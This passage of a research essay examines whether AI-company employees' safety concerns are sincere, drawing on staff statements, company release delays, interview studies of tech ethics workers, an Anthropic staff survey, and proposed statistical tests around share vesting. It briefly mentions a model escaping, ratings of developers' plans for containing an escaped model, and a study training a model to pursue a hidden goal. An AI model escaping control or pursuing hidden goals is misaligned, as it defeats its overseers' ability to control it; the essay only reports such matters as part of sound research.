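| Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons (February 2026) | Military contracts, and perhaps government retaliation | Moderate, so about half stayed anonymous |
| Reject Google's classified contract (April 2026) | Business that rivals would take | Higher for named and senior signers |
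| Build tools to slow everyone (July 2026) | Little for now | Low, at least where the employer agreed |
| Stop training new models (November 2026) | Possibly much of the company's value | Dismissal and unvested shares, if identified |

The people who told Axios that training should stop made the most expensive demand, and because they were anonymous, they could expect no public credit for it. Sincere concern is therefore the most likely explanation, at least for those who still owned shares. But staying anonymous also let them keep their jobs and equity, so we don't know how much they would give up.

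Staff also discussed keeping future models inside the company. The company would lose sales but could still use the models to speed up its own research and stay ahead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### What the companies held back

Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved, a research tool it had never planned to sell.

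OpenAI made a larger commercial sacrifice in August, when it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two, said that same week that its models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By early September, OpenAI was planning to release Astra broadly but limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

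OpenAI hasn't said how much these delays cost. It was preparing to go public and competing with Anthropic for customers at the time, so the delays probably lost it sales. They may also have prevented another security breach, which would have been expensive and worried investors.

Anthropic gave up less in its clearest example of restraint. In August it said it had no plans to release a stronger model, which it called Model 2. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell. Its spokesperson later told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence of restraint, because delaying training holds back the company's own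 research as well as its sales.

Both companies also lost time because of the government. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays may have cost more than some of the voluntary ones, but they aren't evidence of the companies' values, since neither had much choice.

Guidelight AI Standards, whose chief scientist is a former OpenAI safety researcher, graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped model, according to the design company ZURB. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused some work and described how. Anthropic and Meta came last, although nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed the July statement. A company with a low grade may still have a plan, because its lawyers may have advised against publishing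 promises it might fail to keep.

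## Interviews, surveys and better tests of sincerity

Academics have interviewed technology workers more systematically than Axios did in November, and Anthropic has surveyed its own staff. Most of the academic interviews took place before AI developers' shares made so many people rich, and few concern catastrophic risk. But they cover the ordinary working lives of people who try to make a product safer without quitting or going public, which resignations and open letters leave out.

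### Staff whose job is ethics

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. Most interviewees were "ethics owners", whose job was to make their employer's products more ethical. Two were outspoken workers with no management role.

Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners worked within three assumptions common in the industry: talented people can handle any problem, social problems have technical solutions, and the market rewards the best solutions. It was therefore much easier for an ethics owner to propose a checklist than to propose not building something. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. An executive worried that a company following rules that didn't yet exist would be at a disadvantage. Anthropic now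 takes a similar position when it says that any slowdown must cover the whole industry.

At industry workshops, people routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away, and they were quick to criticize officials who didn't grasp technical details. This fits Gouldner's prediction that experts will want experts to decide. Metcalf and colleagues still saw no reason to doubt that technology workers try to do good, ethical work. They assumed this rather than showed it, since an interview can't easily expose someone who only pretends to care.

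For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former AI ethics staff. Many of the others refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample probably leaves out the people with the most to hide or lose. Four of those who agreed to an interview wouldn't let the interviewer record them.

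Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff but had launch dates and targets to meet. Few ethics staff could require product changes. An intern had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to build the relationships he needed. A director who oversaw automated systems said he had never had to consult the fairness team because his company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias. Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

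Individuals bore the risk of objecting. One man, given the pseudonym Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a serious problem appeared near a launch, and he found that nothing would protect him if he did. Nobody outside the company would have counted his departure as a protest.

Another interviewee, Kate, said she rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is the reverse of strategic framing, because she hid a moral motive behind a commercial one. If many AI safety staff do the same, an outsider reading their internal messages would underestimate how much they care.

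### Money and the freedom to object

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about something they were asked to build. They advertised the survey on Twitter, message boards and the programming site Stack Overflow in 2022, received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common concern (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). People with a concern had more reason to answer, so these numbers don't show how common such concerns are.

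Some of the engineers risked or gave up work over their objections. One refused to rush out a hospital software update that might harm patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers reconsidered. Another warned a client that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance, and quit when his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. A contractor who turned down a job on principle later learned that the company had hired someone else, and wished he had taken the contract and done it badly.

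Respondents often said that whether they could act depended on money. Debts, children and work visas kept people quiet, while savings made it easier to object. One man no longer needed his salary after his father died and left him life insurance money. Several people also found it harder to object to a boss they liked, and one found it easier when working remotely because he cared less what his manager thought.

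Equity could make staff either less or more willing to criticise their employer. Unvested shares give an employee a reason to keep quiet, but an engineer who has sold $5 million of vested shares can afford to be fired. If she starts criticising her employer after the sale, she may have kept quiet earlier to protect the share price, or because she worried about paying her mortgage if she lost her job.

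A larger survey of 421 developers, by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found that over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that most also said they would ignore the problem if put in a compromising position. Regret alone is poor evidence of commitment, since it requires no sacrifice and these developers still worked there.

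### What AI researchers tell interviewers

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace a community that grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism and fears of human extinction, and study how it maintains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the community's debates about how to do the most good and takes a job building language models.

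A student like that didn't start worrying about AI because of her equity. But if a thousand employees learned from the same books and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions would be. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that almost any safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI developer. Someone who changed her mind about AI risk, or about the company, might have to disappoint most of the people she knows.

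More recently, the journalist Jasmine Sun drew on more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy specialists for her New York Times essay on fears of a "permanent underclass", as she explains in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026). She also had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at AI developers, and asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left.

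80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) summarises the reasons these researchers gave for carrying on. They hoped for enormous benefits such as cures for all diseases, thought somebody would build the technology anyway, and wanted a stake in the future for themselves and their families. The conversations were off the record, so they had little to gain by sounding alarmed. This is evidence against strategic framing, at least about jobs, although Sun chose whom to interview and nobody else can check the answers.

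People may want shares in an AI developer because of what they believe about AI, which makes the relationship between shares and beliefs harder to interpret. Someone who expects AI to replace most workers, for example, has a good reason to want them. If researchers found that the employees with the most equity also expected the most from AI, those employees might have held that belief before they acquired the equity.

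Sun also found that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that people there admire founders who promise to disrupt things. An engineer who trains models and warns about extinction may therefore lose standing among her immediate colleagues, even if effective altruists respect her. Sun thinks technical safety researchers are partly protected from this, thanks to respected figures such as Geoffrey Hinton.

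A few influential people told Sun they didn't mind whether humans stayed in charge, though she doesn't think this view is common at AI developers. If any of them publicly promised to keep humans in control, that would be strategic framing, but readers can't check whether any did because she kept their names secret.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In October 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its staff's expectations with the public's. It polled 1,334 employees between 9 and 12 August, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults that month, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the response rate was about 25% if it invited everyone. Of the employees polled, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of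 the public.

The two groups agreed much more about the present than about the future. About a quarter of each thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, but nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if better access to models explained the gap, the groups should disagree about the present too. This is a fair point, but staff have also watched from the inside as several generations of models improved, which helps them judge the trend.

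Anthropic staff's financial interest could explain some of their optimism, because the company's value depends on what AI will be able to do. But they also made a forecast that doesn't help the company. Most expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, up from 4.2%, while most of the public expected about 8% or less, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查* (2026). The staff's answers also implied economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public.

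The reported results are about capabilities, work and the economy, so they don't show how many staff fear a catastrophe or would support a pause. No AI developer seems to have published a staff survey on either question. The closest substitute is a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and many of the respondents were academics.

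### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

Even if a survey showed that every employee was sincere, the company might still act recklessly. Shareholders can't lose more than their investment, so for a company that cared only about its finances, destroying the world would be no worse than going bankrupt. Suppose it must choose between a fast plan with a 1% chance of killing everyone and a slow plan with a 5% chance of bankruptcy. Shareholders have a 99% chance of keeping their company under the fast plan and a 95% chance under the slow one. Almost everyone who works there would presumably prefer the slow plan.

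The company could still end up with the fast plan without anybody plotting it. Worried people may refuse to join, or leave because managers ignore them. Those who stay may each think the company would replace them if they objected. Managers can also divide the work so that few people know how dangerous the whole project is. In an online discussion of this argument, an OpenAI employee wrote that most people anywhere treat their job as just a job and have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading. He thought colleagues who left over extinction risk had mostly felt sidelined, and he could name only one person who had arguably been fired for acting on beliefs about that risk.

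Careful procedures can also add up to a reckless result. Metcalf and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers followed NASA's rules and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. If a company approves 20 releases, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The people who approved each release could honestly say that the risk had been small.

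However, the argument can be used to excuse too much. Some people have a lot of power over a company's decisions. Anthropic delayed pretraining a model to improve security and OpenAI held back Astra, so their executives can't claim that competition leaves them no choice. An executive who can delay a model but chooses not to bears more responsibility than an engineer who learned about the danger from the news.

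Staff might also choose the fast plan themselves. Many believe that if their company went bankrupt, a less careful one would take its place. If the company is already doing what its employees want, giving them more power wouldn't make it safer. A secret ballot on a real decision could show whether staff disagree with their leaders or share their reasoning. Whistleblower protection and a staff vote might help if they disagree, but if they agree, having people with no stake in the company examine the reasoning would be more useful.

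### Six tests

Interviewers mostly learn what people say about themselves. The tests in the table compare what people say with what they do, or with what they say when circumstances change.

| Test | If commitment is sincere | If belief is motivated | If framing is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare staff before and after their first shares vest | Little change | Little sudden change | More criticism soon after vesting |
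| Compare recruits who got shares at different prices | Similar views | More trust in the employer among those with bigger gains | More public praise from those with bigger gains, but no more private trust |
| Offer choices between jobs | Accept less pay for stronger safeguards | The same, but overrate the employer's own safeguards | Accept little or no pay cut |
| Hide individual answers in a list | As much concern as in public | As much concern as in public | Less concern than in public |
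| Score forecasts | No bias towards the employer | Underestimate the employer's risks, even when paid for accuracy | Accurate in private, flattering in public |
| Check political donations | Support rules that would bind the employer | Support the rules that suit the employer | Donate to opponents of rules they praise |

Researchers could compare employees just before and just after their first shares vest. Start dates determine when that happens, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. At Anthropic, the first shares vest after six months. OpenAI dropped the same six-month requirement in late 2025, so researchers could also compare its recruits from before and after the change with Anthropic's recruits from the same months. Public statements would be too rare for these comparisons. Anthropic grew by about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and if 0.2% of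 a month's recruits criticised the company in a given month, that would be less than one person. Researchers would therefore have to survey recruits privately.

*Share prices.* As in the earlier example, $1 million in Anthropic shares from March 2025 would have grown to about $24 million by the listing, before dilution. Someone who got the same grant at a valuation of $170 billion would have had

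$1 million × (1,500 ÷ 170) ≈ $8.8 million.

If employees were hired a few weeks apart for the same job, luck would explain much of the difference between their holdings. This is about as close as real careers come to the random assignment that made the share experiments in Israel and England convincing. But researchers couldn't simply compare everyone hired in 2025 with everyone hired in 2026, because the mix of hires changed. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that junior people fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and that sales, finance and recruitment grew faster than technical departments.

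Researchers could show staff pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in pay, equity, research freedom and whether outside evaluators can block a release. If people are equally happy with $800,000 at a company without such a veto and $650,000 at a company with one, they value the veto at $150,000 a year. Hiding the company names would show whether staff like the safeguards or just like their employer. People lose nothing by accepting an imaginary pay cut, but their answers could be given real consequences. In a 2019 study, Judd Kessler, Corinne Low and Colin Sullivan had employers rate invented CVs and used the ratings to match them with real candidates. A recruitment firm could similarly ask AI researchers who want job offers to rate imaginary jobs, then use the ratings to match them with real ones.

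*Lists.* In a list experiment, half of the staff see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My company should stop training new models." If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30% of staff want to stop, and nobody has revealed their own answer. The price of this privacy is precision. With 1,334 people, as in Anthropic's survey, and a typical spread in the answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error would be

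1.96 × √(1/667 + 1/667) ≈ 0.11,

so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 41%. A list experiment could expose strategic framing or fear of colleagues, but not a motivated belief.

Researchers could test sincerity by asking staff at Anthropic and OpenAI to forecast whether each company will have a serious security breach within a year. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If a breach occurs, a forecast of 5% scores 0.90 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Insiders know more about their own company, so they should predict its breaches better than staff at the other company do. If staff at both companies instead underestimated the risk at their own, motivated belief would be a likely explanation. The test needs dozens of questions because one breach proves little, and it cannot use forecasts of extinction, which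 nobody could score if they came true. Anthropic's survey already contains forecasts that researchers can check in 2027 and 2030, but those are about AI in general.

Researchers could compare AI staff's political donations with the positions of the candidates who receive them, because the US Federal Election Commission publishes the names and employers of people who give more than $200 to a federal campaign. But people give to politicians for many reasons, such as their positions on taxes or abortion. The legal limit of $3,500 per candidate per election is also tiny next to a multimillion-dollar holding, so a donation can show a preference without requiring much sacrifice.

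Research papers are another public record. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about using human feedback better, which also makes products more useful. Only one described creating a misbehaving model to study it, and none dealt with the safety of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on these neglected subjects.

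Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misbehaving models, including one in March 2025 in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. This may mean staff's values lead them to do research the company has little commercial reason to want, but such papers also bring attention and attract recruits. What a company publishes depends on its reviewers too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said people avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved.

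### When the lock-up ends

The end of Anthropic's lock-up will be an unusually large test, because thousands of people will become able to sell shares at about the same time. Anthropic is lifting its restrictions in stages, but suppose for simplicity that all 5,300 employees can sell from a single day. If 0.2% of them publicly criticise the company's safety in an average month before that day and 0.4% afterwards, the number of critics rises from about 11 a month to about 21.

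A doubling sounds dramatic, but small counts vary a lot by chance. A rough test divides the difference between two counts by the square root of their total, and researchers usually want a result above 1.96, which chance alone would produce, in either direction, about one time in 20. One month on each side gives

(21 − 11) ÷ √(21 + 11) ≈ 1.77,

which falls just short. Even if the true rate had doubled, a one-month test would miss it about half the time. With three months on each side, the counts would be about 32 and 64:

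(64 − 32) ÷ √(64 + 32) ≈ 3.27.

That passes easily. But critics tend to speak out in clusters, because one resignation prompts others to comment. If this clustering doubled the variance of the counts, the three-month result would fall to about 2.3, which would still pass.

Passing the test would show that something changed, but not that shares had kept people quiet. New wealth could produce the same pattern, as it did for the engineer with the life insurance money. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by looking separately at Anthropic staff who had already sold $1 million or more in the company's earlier share sales, and so could afford to lose their jobs before the lock-up ended. If they also became more critical once they could sell the rest, a wish to protect the share price would explain their earlier restraint better than a lack of money.

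Planned departures are another problem, because some employees will have decided months earlier to leave as soon as they can sell, and people speak more freely after they leave. Researchers should therefore follow everyone who worked at Anthropic on a chosen date before the lock-up ended, and report separately on those who stayed and those who left. They should count people rather than posts, so that one angry person who posts often isn't mistaken for many. The readers who classify the statements shouldn't see the dates.

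News such as a model escaping in the same month could also increase criticism, whether or not anyone had sold shares. OpenAI's staff would be a reasonable comparison group, provided that OpenAI didn't list or hold a large share sale in the same period. If the number of critics at OpenAI rose from 40 to 60 over the same six months, criticism would have doubled at Anthropic and risen by half at OpenAI, and only the difference could be due to the lock-up. With counts this small, the result for that difference would be about 1, far below the threshold. If OpenAI's count had stayed at 40, the result would be about 2.2, and the lock-up would be a much more plausible cause.

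Anthropic's newest recruits could be a second comparison group, because they would see the same news and work for the same managers but have no vested shares to sell. There might be too few critics among them to count, so a private survey would be more useful here too. Researchers can collect old public posts at any time, but they would need to start the survey before the lock-up ends to learn what people privately thought before they sold.
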